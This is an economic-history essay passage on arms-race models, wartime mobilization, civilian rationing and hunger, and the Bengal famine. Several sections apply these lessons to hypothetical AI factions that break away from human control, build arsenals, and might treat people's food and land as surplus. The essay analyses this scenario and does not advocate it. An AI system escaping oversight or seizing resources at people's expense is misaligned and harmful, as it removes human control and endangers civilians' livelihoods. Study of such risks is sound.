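In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two unarmed rivals each value a prize at 100 units, and k is 0.04. If one of them spends a single unit on arms, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. That extra chance is worth about one unit, which is what the rival spent, so neither gains by starting a race and peace lasts without a treaty. In another example, one rival values the prize at 400 units and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 units on arms, and the second spends nothing and accepts a 6.7% chance of winning.

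This peace is easily lost, because both rivals would start to arm if k were higher or if, at the same k, the prize were worth more than 100 to each of them. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) examines contests of this type with several rivals, in which the best-armed rival almost always wins. If all the rivals value the prize equally, some may drop out completely, but at least two will sometimes spend nearly as much as it is worth.

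It is hard to say which formula would suit AI factions. Hirshleifer expected the ratio version to apply on an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and weapons never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference version to apply where the loser has places to hide and the winner gets tired or distracted. Robots don't get tired, and it would be hard to hide from a faction with good satellites, which suggests the ratio version and constant arming. But a faction could copy itself onto computers buried in a thousand places, which looks more like the difference version.

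### What conflict has cost in practice

Skaperdas and Vaidya collect estimates of what conflict costs real economies. To persuade other economists that these costs are too large to ignore, they compare them with a standard topic in economics textbooks, the losses that arise when taxes and tariffs discourage worthwhile work and trade. Estimates of those losses range from 0.5% to about 2.5% of national income for taxes and from 0.01% to 0.2% for trade restrictions.

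The costs of conflict are usually much higher. Benmelech and Monteiro studied 115 conflicts over the past 75 years and found that countries at war lost, on average, a cumulative 13% of national income in the ten years after the conflict began, and 20% in civil wars. Blomberg and Hess estimated the welfare cost of conflict over thirty years at about 8% of consumption for the average country and around half for many poor countries. Organized crime can do similar damage. When mafia activity suddenly increased in two regions of southern Italy, output per person fell 16% below that of comparable regions.

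These figures show that conflict can make people much poorer, but they don't test the guns-and-butter formulas directly. They include the effects of bombed bridges, frightened investors and lost trade, whereas the formulas predict only what rivals spend on arms. The world's military spending in 2023 was about 2.3% of its income, far below the half or nine-tenths that the formulas predict when everything is open to seizure. With two equal rivals and m equal to 1, spending of 2.3% would mean that only about a twentieth of output was open to seizure. That sounds plausible, but it isn't evidence that the model is right, because some value of s would match almost any level of spending. Nobody could look up the correct value of m either. In their 2007 survey of the field, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest success function from data.

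The gap between 2.3% and nine-tenths suggests that security matters more than the number of rivals, since the world has nearly 200 states and most of them spend little on arms. Skaperdas and Vaidya attribute low conflict costs to courts, capable governments, international law and shared norms, which took a long time to develop and are probably easier to destroy than to build. AI factions that broke away from human control might respect existing borders and property rights, because each would have something to lose if the others stopped doing so. Otherwise, they would have to build that kind of security themselves during an arms race.

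## Do arms races in peacetime grow until they take over the economy?

The guns-and-butter model predicts how much rivals spend on arms in a single round, but an arms race goes on for years, with each side adding arms in response to the other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe that process in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. According to *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020), Richardson's two equations have shaped thinking about arms races much as supply and demand have shaped thinking about markets.

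### Fear, fatigue and grievance

Call the two countries' stocks of arms x and y. Richardson's equations give the speed at which each stock grows or shrinks:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, ky represents fear, because the country arms faster when its neighbour has more arms. The term −ax represents fatigue, because a country with a large stock finds it harder to pay for more. The constant g represents grievance, such as an old quarrel over a province, which would make the country arm even if its neighbour had no weapons. The letters l, b and h have the same meanings for the second country as k, a and g have for the first.

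The race settles down if ab is greater than kl and runs away if kl is greater than ab. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) describes this as a comparison between economic self-restraint and mutual fear. Because k and l are multiplied, one country's weak reaction can offset the other's strong one. For example, if a and b are both 1, the race settles when k = 2 and l = 0.4, because kl is 0.8.

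If the two countries are exactly alike, start with no arms, and have a = 1, each country's arms grow at the rate (k − 1)x + g. If k is 0.9, growth stops when 0.1x equals g, so arms settle at ten times g. If k is 1.1, fear always outweighs fatigue and growth never stops.

| Years | Arms if k = 0.9 | Arms if k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95g | 1.05g |
| 10 | 6.3g | 17g |
| 30 | 9.5g | 191g |
| 50 | 9.9g | 1,474g |

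After one year, hardly anyone could tell the two races apart. Even a race that levels off may not be safe, because at k = 0.99 it does so at a hundred times g, which might be more than either country can afford. The equations contain no budget, so they can't show how much either country can afford. Smith notes that Richardson expected runaway growth to end in war, though in principle it could end in bankruptcy, and that economists usually fix the model by adding national income.

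Extra rivals make a runaway arms race more likely. Suppose a third identical country joins and each reacts to the combined arms of the other two. At k = 0.6, two countries would settle at 2.5g, but three would arm without limit, because each would be reacting to twice as many arms. Ten countries would settle only if k were below one-ninth.

Slow reactions can also upset a race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay for gathering intelligence, debating in parliament and building factories. Past a certain delay, each side keeps overcorrecting, like someone adjusting a shower whose hot water takes a minute to arrive. In the example with k = 0.9 and time measured in years, a delay of about ten months is enough to start ever-widening swings. An earlier analysis had put the threshold three times higher.

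### Europe before 1914

Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of the two European alliances before the First World War. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases were about £6 million, £10 million, £24 million and £50 million, each roughly double the one before. If the doubling had continued, the four countries would have spent about £3.4 billion in 1918, nearly twelve times as much as in 1913. War broke out in 1914, so we don't know when their taxpayers would have refused to pay for further increases.

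The numbers fit a runaway race, but Smith points out that spending could grow in the same way because of arms makers' influence at home, or because both sides were reacting to a third country. Surveys of later research find little evidence that military budgets follow stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan came closest between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

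The naval race between Britain and Germany shows how ordinary politics can slow an arms race. Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest combined, so its fleet had to grow with its rivals' fleets, much as in Richardson's equations. Yet Britain began paying old-age pensions in 1909, the year of its worst panic over German battleships, and its government proposed higher taxes on the rich to pay for both the pensions and the ships. Germany's government found it harder to raise taxes. By 1912 it was giving the army priority, and Britain stayed ahead at sea. Neither country spent more than a few per cent of its national income on arms, and neither population went hungry because of the battleships.

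### Rearmament in the 1930s

Germany rearmed much faster after Hitler came to power in 1933. At first, arms production and consumption could grow together, because the Depression had left millions of people and many factories idle. As the idle capacity ran out, the two began to compete. Germany was short of foreign currency, so money spent on imported iron ore could not be spent on imported fats and animal feed. Shoppers had trouble finding butter and meat. The government held wages down, and consumption lagged far behind output, although there was no mass hunger.

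Japan's finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, borrowed heavily in the early 1930s, partly to pay for the army, and the spending helped to end the slump. Once the economy had recovered, he tried to hold down military budgets. Rebel officers murdered him in February 1936, and military spending then rose steeply. Japan's full-scale war with China began in July 1937, so its military spending after that date was wartime spending.

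Germany had a similar, less bloody episode. Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, had devised ways to finance rearmament but later wanted to slow it down. Hitler dismissed him in January 1939. In Richardson's terms, both countries reduced their fatigue by removing people who argued for restraint. Fatigue therefore depends on who is allowed to object, as well as on how much a country can afford.

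Both governments wanted territory, so neither was simply responding to its neighbours' weapons. In Richardson's model, most of that ambition would have to go into the grievance term, which the model doesn't explain.

### The garrison state

In *The Garrison State*, the American political scientist Lasswell (1941) imagined what would happen if this kind of mobilization became permanent. He thought power might pass from businessmen to soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence". The soldiers would learn to manage factories and public opinion, and they would abolish elections and make everyone work. He called this outcome probable but not inevitable.

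In Lasswell's account, the rulers would deliberately keep civilian consumption below what the economy could provide, because they wanted more weapons and regarded comfort as frivolous. War scares would keep people willing to go without. If too many scares passed without fighting, the rulers might want some bloodshed to restore discipline. They would also even out incomes a little, to keep up morale among the people they needed. Unskilled workers would fare worst, since factories and armies had less and less use for them.

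The United States spent the next half-century in an arms race without becoming a state of this kind. It kept a large permanent military and spent a bigger share of its income on it than in earlier periods of peace. But it held elections, left most factories in private hands, and produced enormous numbers of cars and televisions. As the economy grew, the share spent on the military fell well below its 1950s level.

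*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) explains how the United States organized its Cold War effort at home. War, or the threat of it, usually makes governments stronger, because they tax more, draft soldiers, direct industry and discourage dissent. Friedberg argues that Americans' long-standing suspicion of state power, which is built into their institutions, kept the Cold War from strengthening their government as much as it otherwise would have. President Eisenhower, for example, worried that a huge military budget would hurt the economy, and relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than large armies.

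In a review, Domin (2002) finds the argument convincing but also mentions geography and the comparative absence of military threats. Their effects are hard to separate from those of political culture. A country with oceans on two sides can distrust its generals at less risk, and we can't observe how the United States would have acted in the Cold War with a Soviet army in Canada.

North Korea is closer to Lasswell's picture. It has one of the world's largest armies, though its population is about half of South Korea's, and its rulers have put the military ahead of consumption for decades. Its people have often been short of food. But the country also suffers from bad farm policy, isolation and the loss of Soviet aid, so the hunger can't be blamed on the arms race alone.

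### How heavy was the Soviet burden?

Nobody knows exactly what share of its income the Soviet Union spent on arms. The published defence budget left out much of the cost, and official prices bore little relation to the resources needed to make a tank. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) therefore counted Soviet weapons and soldiers and estimated what they would cost. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share, having concluded that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it used to think, rather than that Soviet forces were twice as large.

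Some critics thought the new estimate was still far too low, partly because they disagreed about the size of the Soviet economy. An army that costs 10 units takes a tenth of an economy of 100 but a fifth of an economy of 50, so anyone who thought the Soviet economy was smaller than it looked would also think its military burden was heavier.

People also disagree about whether the burden helped cause the Soviet Union's collapse. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, a study guide to Friedberg's book, describes a Soviet system that "overinvested in military power to the point of systemic collapse". The Claremont Review of Books also contrasts the two countries, suggesting that limits on government helped the United States stay economically and technologically dynamic.

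Others put more weight on central planning, which wasted resources in civilian as well as military factories, on the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, and on Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, which weakened the Communist Party's control. The Soviet Union had carried a heavy military burden for decades before it collapsed, so the burden alone can't explain why it fell in 1991. It could still have made the country poorer and less able to cope with its other problems.

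The arms race certainly left Soviet consumers worse off. They queued for meat and waited years for a car. But from the early 1970s their government spent scarce foreign currency on large grain imports, partly to feed livestock so that people could eat more meat. Much of the grain came from the United States, the country it was racing against. Soviet leaders evidently saw discontented consumers, as well as the United States, as a danger.

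### Military spending today

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, or 2.5% of its income, according to the research institute SIPRI (2026). Ahram Online's *Global military spending surges on insecurity* reported that this was the highest share since 2009. Spending was 41% higher than in 2016 after adjusting for inflation, but its share of income had risen only from 2.2% to 2.5% because economies had grown too.

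China is a clearer example. Its military spending has risen for 31 years in a row and grew by 62% between 2016 and 2025, yet SIPRI estimates that it took 1.7% of national income in both 2016 and 2025. A country can therefore increase its military spending for a decade without spending a larger share of its income on it.

Some countries spend a much larger share of their income on the military. Algeria, which has a long-standing dispute with Morocco over Western Sahara, spends 8.8% of its income and a quarter of its government budget on it. Even 8.8% is far below the half that goes to arms in the simplest guns-and-butter example. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) collects figures for 161 countries over 75 years, including most of the Cold War. Military spending averaged 2.74% of income, and half of the observations were below 1.91%.

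Military spending can rise much higher in war. Ukraine spent 3.7% of its national income on the military in 2016 and an estimated 40% in 2025. Russia, with a much larger economy, spent 7.5% in 2025, and its budget for civilian social policy has shrunk steadily since 2022. Even countries at peace may loosen their budget limits when a war starts nearby. Germany normally limits government borrowing, but in 2025 it exempted military spending above 1% of national income from those limits.

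### Do arms races lead to war?

The modest cost of arms races in peacetime would not be very reassuring if they usually led to war. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined serious disputes between great powers and seemed to find a very strong connection between arms races and war. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

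Critics couldn't reproduce Wallace's measure of arms races, which might have counted a build-up by one side as a race. They also found that he had split the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so most of his evidence came from a few enormous events. A recount with different rules found that three of the 13 disputes that followed arms races became wars, compared with nine of the 73 other disputes. With so few cases, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

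Later work tried several definitions of an arms race and several lists of disputes. Disputes were still more likely to become wars if they followed an arms race, but the link was much weaker than in the original study. In one typical comparison, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of 204 other disputes (8%). The link remained without the contested cases from the world wars.

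So war was about three times as likely after an arms race, but most of the disputes still ended without war. The arms didn't necessarily cause the wars, since countries that expect to fight each other have a reason to buy weapons beforehand.

Benmelech and Monteiro asked a slightly different question, whether higher military spending is followed by more armed conflict. They found no effect in the short run, but a 12% increase in a country's spending was associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. The likelihood fell by 3.6% in democracies and rose by 0.84% in autocracies. Wars were also deadlier when countries had spent more. However, most of the conflicts in these data are civil wars, and a government that buys helicopters to deter rebels isn't in an arms race with an equal.

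Nuclear weapons may have made rivals more careful. *Racing Towards Risk* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that nuclear arms races have not inevitably led to nuclear war, though they carry other risks. The most important example, the race between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without the total mobilization that a long war between them would have required, but it is only one case.

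### What would slow down an AI faction?

No AI faction has ever taken part in an arms race, so any answer has to be inferred from what slowed people down.

Taxpayers and voters could not restrain the arms buildup of a faction that owned its mines and power stations. They still could if elected governments kept control of AI systems, though Germany's change to its borrowing rule suggests that this restraint weakens when people are frightened.

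The need for consumer goods would disappear along with the need for workers. A faction with robot workers and good enough weapons would have no reason to import grain as Soviet leaders did. Lasswell's forecast for unskilled workers would also apply to surgeons and generals.

Fatigue would probably weaken but not disappear. Smith notes that the number a can represent exhaustion, bureaucratic delay, or movement toward a level of arms that a country considers sufficient. Machines don't get tired of an arms race, but their weapons rust and their chips fail. A faction that loses a tenth of its arsenal to wear every year has to build that much to keep its arsenal the same size. A faction could also decide that it had enough weapons. Even a modest loss of restraint might matter, though. In the example with k = 0.9, lowering a from 1 to 0.8 on both sides turns a race that levels off into one that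 grows without limit.

AI factions might be able to observe each other accurately and adjust within days, and so avoid the swings that come from slow reactions. But a faction that could switch its factories to making weapons in a week would frighten its rivals even when it had few weapons, which would make k larger.

AI systems might also be better at foreseeing where the race was heading. Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Two capable AI systems could work out the next fifty years of the race and see that both would be better off stopping. Like the United States and the Soviet Union, each would still need a way to check that the other had stopped.

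There is also reason for caution in applying the human record to a machine economy, where machines do the production and most of the output goes to building and running more machines. When a country spends 2% of its income on arms, much of the other 98% feeds, houses and entertains its people, but in a machine economy the rest might not benefit people at all.

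## What happened to civilians' living standards when whole economies went to war?

Peacetime arms races rarely take more than a few per cent of a country's income. In the two world wars, several governments took half or more of it for years. Millions of civilians went hungry, but the share of income a country spent on the war was a poor guide to how well its people ate.

### How a government takes half of an economy

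A war uses up labour and goods, so a government needs more than money to fight one. Suppose a country's people earn 100 units of income and spend it all on 100 units of consumer goods. The government then moves workers and steel into making shells, and the supply of consumer goods falls to 60 units. The shell makers still draw wages, so people still have 100 units of income to spend. If nobody intervenes, prices rise by two-thirds and the 60 units sell for 100. People end up with less food and clothing, and those with the least money give up the things they need most.

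The British economist John Maynard Keynes called this excess of spending power over goods an inflationary gap. In 1939 he proposed closing it with higher taxes and compulsory savings that people would get back after the war. In the example, taxes of 25 and savings of 15 would leave people with 60 units to spend on 60 units of goods, at the old prices. War bonds have the same effect, because a family that buys a bond instead of a coat goes without the coat now. Borrowing at home can't make next year's harvest available now, so only foreign lenders can supply extra goods during the war.

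Britain used all these methods, as Stephen Broadberry describes in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War*. By 1940 the government taxed excess profits at 100%, but taxes covered only 35% of its spending. It borrowed most of the rest and created a little new money. Retail prices rose by about half during the war, whereas they had roughly doubled in the First World War, when the government was slower to control spending.

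A government can also forbid shops from raising prices. That alone leads to empty shelves, since the first customers can buy everything. Rationing solves this by limiting what each customer may buy. Officials also decide which factories get steel and where people work. Britain concentrated its civilian industries in fewer, larger factories and used the freed buildings and workers for the war. The United States relied more on pay and contracts, and never had to direct industrial workers to particular jobs.

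### What the six great powers gave up

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the share of national income that the six great powers spent on the war in 1943: 21% in Italy, 42% in the United States, 43% in Japan, 55% in Britain, 61% in the Soviet Union and 70% in Germany.

The table gives each country's highest recorded share and compares its total output in that year with 1938. The last column draws on chapters by Richard Overy and Cormac Ó Gráda in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, and on Harrison's *The Soviet Union* (1998). Japan and Italy lack comparable consumption figures, so the column gives their food supply instead.

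| Country | Peak share spent on war | Output compared with 1938 | Civilian consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% (1944) | 87% higher | Disputed |
| Britain | 55% (1943) | 27% higher | Down 13% per head, 1938–42 |
| Germany | 70% (1943) | 21% higher | Down 25% per head, 1938–42 |
| Soviet Union | 61% (1943) | 15% lower | Down about 40% per worker, 1940–43 |
| Japan | 76% (1944) | 12% higher | Daily calories down from 2,000 to 1,900 by 1944 |
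| Italy | 23% (1941) | 2% higher | Daily calories down from 2,600 to 1,900 by 1944 |

Real societies can therefore devote a share of their resources to war that is of the same order as the half predicted for two equal rivals by the simplest guns-and-butter model, but not for long. Broadberry and Harrison judge that both world wars reached the limit of what a modern economy could then sustain.

Italy spent the smallest share of its income on the war, yet its people lost more than a quarter of their food. It depended on imported fuel and materials, which the Allied blockade cut off, and armies fought on its soil from 1943. Britain spent more than twice that share and kept its people's diet at about 3,000 calories a day.

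Growth explains part of the difference. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) estimates that extra output supplied about two-thirds of the domestically financed increase in war spending in the United States, just over half in Britain and at most a third in Germany. Soviet output fell steeply after the German invasion, so the resources for extra weapons had to be diverted from other uses or come from abroad.

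### The surplus above subsistence

Harrison argues that richer countries also had more to give up, because a high income per head leaves a bigger surplus over basic subsistence that a government can divert to war. In 1938 output per head was about $5,980 in Britain and $2,150 in the Soviet Union, at 1990 prices. If each had put 60% of that into the war, about $2,400 a year would have been left for each person in Britain, but only about $860 in the Soviet Union. Giving up the same share of output could therefore leave people in Britain with shabby clothes while people in the Soviet Union starved.

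Geoffrey Crowther of *The Economist* was already using this idea in 1940 to compare the two sides, as David Edgerton describes in another chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's book. Crowther put the income of Britain and its dominions at 40 units and that of Nazi-controlled Europe at 55. But Britain and the dominions had far fewer people to keep alive, so they could put more of their 40 units into weapons.

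The Soviet Union's dependence on farming made the disadvantage of its poverty worse. Before the war, 57% of Soviet workers were in agriculture, compared with 26% in Germany, 17% in the United States and 6% in Britain. A Soviet farm worker produced only a third as much as a worker elsewhere in the economy, so the government had to keep millions of people in the fields who, in a richer country, could have been soldiers or factory workers.

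Poor countries faced another problem, which Harrison thinks caused several of them to collapse. When factories switch to weapons, they stop making the cloth, nails and ploughs that peasants buy. Peasants then have little reason to sell their grain, so food disappears from the towns. The more successful the mobilization, the sooner this happens. In the First World War, Russia's economy broke down first, then Austria-Hungary's and then Germany's, in order from poorest to richest. China's economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937, although its total output was much larger than Japan's.

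By this reasoning, factions with a highly productive machine economy could fight very hard without starving anyone. If machines raised output per head a hundredfold, the factions that controlled them could use 99% of it for the contest and still leave people as much as they have today. But the remaining 1% would have to include enough food, which depends on land and water as well as factories, and whoever controlled that output would have to choose to leave it to people.

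### How Britain kept its people fed

British consumption fell from 79% of national output in 1938 to 52% in 1943. Output grew by 27% over the same years, so total consumption fell by about a sixth. Most of the drop was in things other than food, as people wore old clothes, drove less and put off buying furniture.

The British government had 50 million ration books ready when it declared war in September 1939. It began rationing bacon, butter and sugar the following January and eventually rationed almost every food except bread and vegetables. Most rations were a fixed weight per person, but the meat ration was a fixed value, so a shopper could choose a small piece of steak or a larger piece of something cheaper. By the spring of 1945, rationing covered about half of all consumer spending on goods.

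Many poor families in Britain ate better during the Second World War than before it. Unemployment had almost vanished, price controls made rations affordable, and mothers and young children could get cheap or free milk. The infant death rate in England and Wales rose early in the war but fell below its prewar level before the war ended. Better diets explain only part of that fall, because new drugs against infection also saved lives.

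Britain also had a lot of outside help. It had relied heavily on imported food before the war and kept importing it throughout. When Germany conquered much of Europe, many Danish, Norwegian, Dutch and Greek merchant ships joined the British side. Importers saved space on ships by bringing in meat and cheese instead of bulky animal feed. By 1944 American aid was adding more than 15% to what the British economy produced, and countries such as Argentina and Australia accepted payment in pounds that they couldn't spend until after the war.

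Britain could import food from countries far from the fighting, some of them neutral. People might have no such help in an arms race between AI factions. If the factions controlled most of the world's land and industry, and all of them were racing, nobody outside the race would have much food to send.

### Did Americans consume more or less?

The older view is that the United States armed for the Second World War without cutting civilian consumption. In 1988 Harrison wrote that American household consumption continued to rise and that the country never had a "shortage" economy. Millions of people were still out of work after the Great Depression when rearmament began, so arms factories could hire them without taking workers from civilian industries.

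The economic historian Robert Higgs challenged this view in a 1992 article, arguing that official statistics exaggerated wartime consumption because they understated inflation. Price controls kept the official price of a shirt steady, but the shirt might be thinner and wear out in half the time, which effectively doubled its price. Some goods were not available at any legal price. Carmakers, for example, stopped making cars for civilians in early 1942. After allowing for such problems, Higgs concluded that consumption per head fell after 1941.

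Price Fishback, in Broadberry and Harrison's book, also finds that output and employment grew but consumption did not. He cites Robert Barro's estimate that each extra dollar of war spending raised national output by only about 60 cents. If that is right, each dollar crowded out about 40 cents of private activity. Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn found a much larger effect, $1.80 of output per dollar, from the beginning of 1939 to the middle of 1942, when the economy still had slack. But they found that the effect fell to 88 cents once manufacturers ran out of spare capacity in late 1941.

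The choice of starting year accounts for some of the disagreement. Harrison's later figures imply that American output, after subtracting war spending, fell 18%, from about $970 billion in 1941 to $800 billion in 1943. Yet the 1943 figure was about the same as in 1938, when the economy was depressed. Neither comparison shows what happened to living standards, because the remaining output includes investment, such as new houses and machines, as well as consumption. The government restricted this investment, which left more output for consumption.

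No one in this debate thinks the war caused mass hunger in the United States. Even on the gloomier estimates, Americans lost only comforts and choice. The dispute matters because the country had the most favourable conditions of any great power, with idle workers, ample land and no fighting on its mainland, and it still isn't clear that people's consumption rose.

### Hunger behind the Soviet front

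The Soviet Union suffered the worst hunger of the six. The German siege of Leningrad killed about a million people, mostly through starvation and related disease. But people also starved in industrial towns that German troops never reached.

Official rations covered about half of the population, mainly soldiers and state employees, and varied with job and status. Bread supplied 80–90% of the rationed calories. According to Harrison, only a privileged minority of essential workers could survive on rations alone. Everyone else had to get more food from vegetable plots or from markets where farmers sold their own produce. Prices in those markets had risen to ten times their prewar level by 1943, while public-sector wages rose only modestly.

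In Siberian towns, the death rate reached 29 per thousand in 1942, compared with 21 in the surrounding countryside. The urban rate later fell, but Harrison attributes this to the most vulnerable people having already died rather than to better conditions. The historian Donald Filtzer found that starvation and tuberculosis, which often kills people already weakened by hunger, were major causes of adult deaths in the Urals and other industrial regions (*Hunger and War*, 2015, edited with Wendy Goldman). Many of the dead had worked in the factories that supplied the army.

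It is hard to say how much of this hunger came from mobilization and how much from the invasion, but Harrison's figures allow a rough calculation. Between 1940 and 1942, Soviet output fell by 34%, while the share going to defence rose from 17% to 61%. Allied aid covered about 5 percentage points of that 61%. The domestic output left for non-defence uses therefore fell by about two-thirds. The rise in the defence share alone would have cut it by nearly half, and the fall in output alone would have cut it by a third.

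So mobilization did at least as much damage as the loss of output, and it also caused some of that loss. In the first months of the war, the government took workers, fuel and machinery from farms, mines and railways. Farm output in 1942 was less than half its 1937 level, partly because Germany had captured good farmland and partly because the army had taken men, horses and tractors. Harrison calls the mobilization excessive and thinks it nearly made the civilian economy collapse. Consumption fell by less than the calculation suggests because the country also stopped replacing worn-out buildings and machines.

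The Soviet economy survived partly because the state could force peasants to hand over food. Collective farming gave the state first claim on the harvest, so peasants couldn't hold back grain as they had in the First World War. This spread the hunger between town and country and kept the factories running. Allied aid reached 10% of Soviet output in 1943 and eased the strain.

### What starved German cities in the First World War?

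Germans went hungry between 1914 and 1918 because the British naval blockade, the army's demands and the government's mistakes all reduced the food supply. The blockade is the best known of these causes, and the three made each other worse.

*The Economics of World War I* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2005) explains Germany's wartime food shortage with a simple model of the food market. Before the war, Germany imported some of its food. The blockade cut off most of those imports, which on its own would have raised prices and reduced consumption. Mobilization then made food more expensive to grow, because the army took young men and horses from the farms. The government fixed food prices below the new cost of production, and farmers responded by producing less, eating more of their own crops or selling on the black market.

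It would be misleading to divide the lost harvest neatly between the blockade and mobilization, because both contributed to farmers' shortage of nitrates. Farmers needed nitrates for fertilizer, and arms makers needed them for high explosives. Germany had imported most of its supply from natural deposits overseas, which the blockade cut off. Its chemical industry learned to make nitrates artificially, but arms makers used up what it produced. There might have been enough for both uses without the blockade, and farmers could have had the artificial supply if arms makers hadn't needed it.

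The German government was more clearly to blame for other mistakes. In 1915 officials had farmers slaughter millions of pigs because the pigs were eating potatoes and grain that people could have eaten. Pork was briefly plentiful, but afterwards Germans had less fat in their diet and farmers had less manure for their fields.

Britain's food supply also came under attack, from German submarines. The government offered farmers higher prices, and they grew more. This suggests that a blockade need not lead to famine if farmers have good reason to produce. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because many ships still reached Britain, and British farmers had unused land to plough.

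The importance of the blockade also depends on how much food Germany had needed from abroad. Broadberry and Harrison treat prewar Germany as a net importer of food, but Broadberry's later chapter in the 2020 collection describes it as self-sufficient. If the later description is more accurate, mobilization and bad policy must account for more of the hunger. Broadberry and Harrison doubt that better policy could have done much for the poorer countries at war, and they count Germany as one of them for this purpose. Low fixed prices usually made matters worse, but a government already short of money would have struggled to pay farmers more.

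Germany fed its army before its cities because, as Broadberry and Harrison put it, "hungry soldiers will not fight." Farmers could eat what they grew, so the food shortage fell mainly on townspeople.

### Why did governments feed civilians?

Governments fed civilians partly because they couldn't fight without them. Harrison estimates that to keep up its war effort, Britain needed about one arms worker for each soldier and two more workers producing food, clothing and other necessities. Taking any more people for the army would have left soldiers without weapons or workers without essentials. In March 1941 Winston Churchill limited the size of the army for this reason.

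Food rationing also reflected the need for soldiers and workers. In most countries soldiers and people in heavy jobs got extra food, while women and children generally got less. Part of the difference was fair, because a coal miner burns more energy than an office clerk. But the Soviet scales went well beyond differences in energy needs, and gave people who could not work some of the smallest rations.

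Fear of revolt may have mattered too. Hunger had helped to bring down the Russian and German monarchies in 1917 and 1918, and some historians have argued that Hitler held back German mobilization to avoid another 1918. In his chapter for Broadberry and Harrison, Overy rejects this account because German consumption fell sharply in the first years of the war and many families were living on potatoes, bread and a little meat. Still, the government never let rations for ordinary Germans fall to starvation level in those years, possibly because it feared unrest.

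People a government neither needed nor feared often fared far worse. Tens of thousands of patients in German asylums died of hunger and related diseases during the First World War. During the Second World War, Germany kept rations up at home partly by seizing food from occupied countries, where millions starved. Britain gave special rations to invalids in Britain while famine killed about two million people in Bengal, which it ruled.

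Britain fed invalids who could neither fight nor make shells, so usefulness to the war effort can't be the whole explanation for who got food. Invalids had relatives who voted, they lived among the people who ran the ration system, and most of their neighbours thought they should eat. Germany starved many Soviet prisoners of war whose labour it could have used, so usefulness didn't guarantee food either.

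In 1943 the British government could not take food away from miners and machinists without losing coal and gun production. An AI faction with robot workers would not need that food to keep production going, so it could treat all of it, and the land that grew it, as surplus.

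## When have states' demands for food, labour and money caused famine?

Britain kept its miners fed because it needed their coal. Other governments have pursued victory or rapid industrial growth so hard that millions of people starved far from any battlefield. Some ordered farmers to hand over grain they needed to live. In Bengal in 1943, war spending helped push the price of rice beyond what poor people could pay.

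These famines are the closest precedents for a shortage caused by AI factions, but only where the government didn't intend to starve people, because deliberate starvation is a form of attack. Historians still disagree about what some of these governments intended.

### How rice became too expensive in Bengal

Bengal was a province of British India with about 60 million people, who lived mainly on rice. Japanese troops captured Rangoon in March 1942 and cut off rice imports from Burma. In October a cyclone struck the coast, and a fungus then spread through the winter crop, which normally supplied nearly three-quarters of the province's rice. The harvest was 17% below the average of the previous four years.

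The war had also brought a boom, with military building in Bengal on a scale the province had never seen. The government of India printed notes to pay for much of the building. Britain promised to refund more than half of India's war spending later, and in the meantime the rules let India's central bank print about two and a half rupees for every rupee Britain owed. People with war jobs had more to spend on rice. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of a maund (37 kg) of rice rose from about 14 rupees in December 1942 to 21 in March 1943 and 37 in August.

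Farm labourers' wages rose much more slowly. In *Poverty and famines*, the economist Sen (1981) used the log books of a farm and a dairy near the town of Bolpur to work out what an unskilled man's daily wage would buy. In the first two columns of figures, December 1941 equals 100.

| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice a day's wage would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 2.5 kg |
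| September 1942 | 114 | 100 | 2.2 kg |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 0.9 kg |
| March 1943 | 271 | 119 | 1.1 kg |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 0.6 kg |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 0.8 kg |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 1.9 kg |

By May 1943 a day's work earned a quarter as much rice as before, and a labourer had to share it with a family. Many labourers earned most of their year's income at the winter harvest, before prices rose most steeply.

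Sen explained the famine in terms of entitlement, his term for the food a person can lawfully get by growing, earning, buying or receiving it. A peasant can eat rice from his own field, but a labourer has to exchange work for rice, and a barber has to exchange haircuts for it. People can therefore starve even when food is plentiful if what they sell loses its value. By the summer of 1943, a haircut in Bolpur bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941, because rice cost more and hungry customers could do without haircuts.

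Across much of the river country, the authorities also removed boats that could carry more than ten people, because they feared a Japanese invasion. Many fishermen and boatmen lost their living as a result, even though the order took no food from anyone.

A survey of 386 villages supports Sen's argument about who was most at risk. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 1.3% of peasant and sharecropping families became destitute, compared with 4.6% of farm labourers' families and 9.6% of fishing families. Another researcher studied five villages in the Faridpur district, where 40% of labourers' families disappeared altogether during 1943.

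Calcutta, where much of India's war production took place, was far safer than the countryside. Employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants, and other residents could buy from controlled shops. Most of the people who starved on the city's streets had walked in from the countryside.

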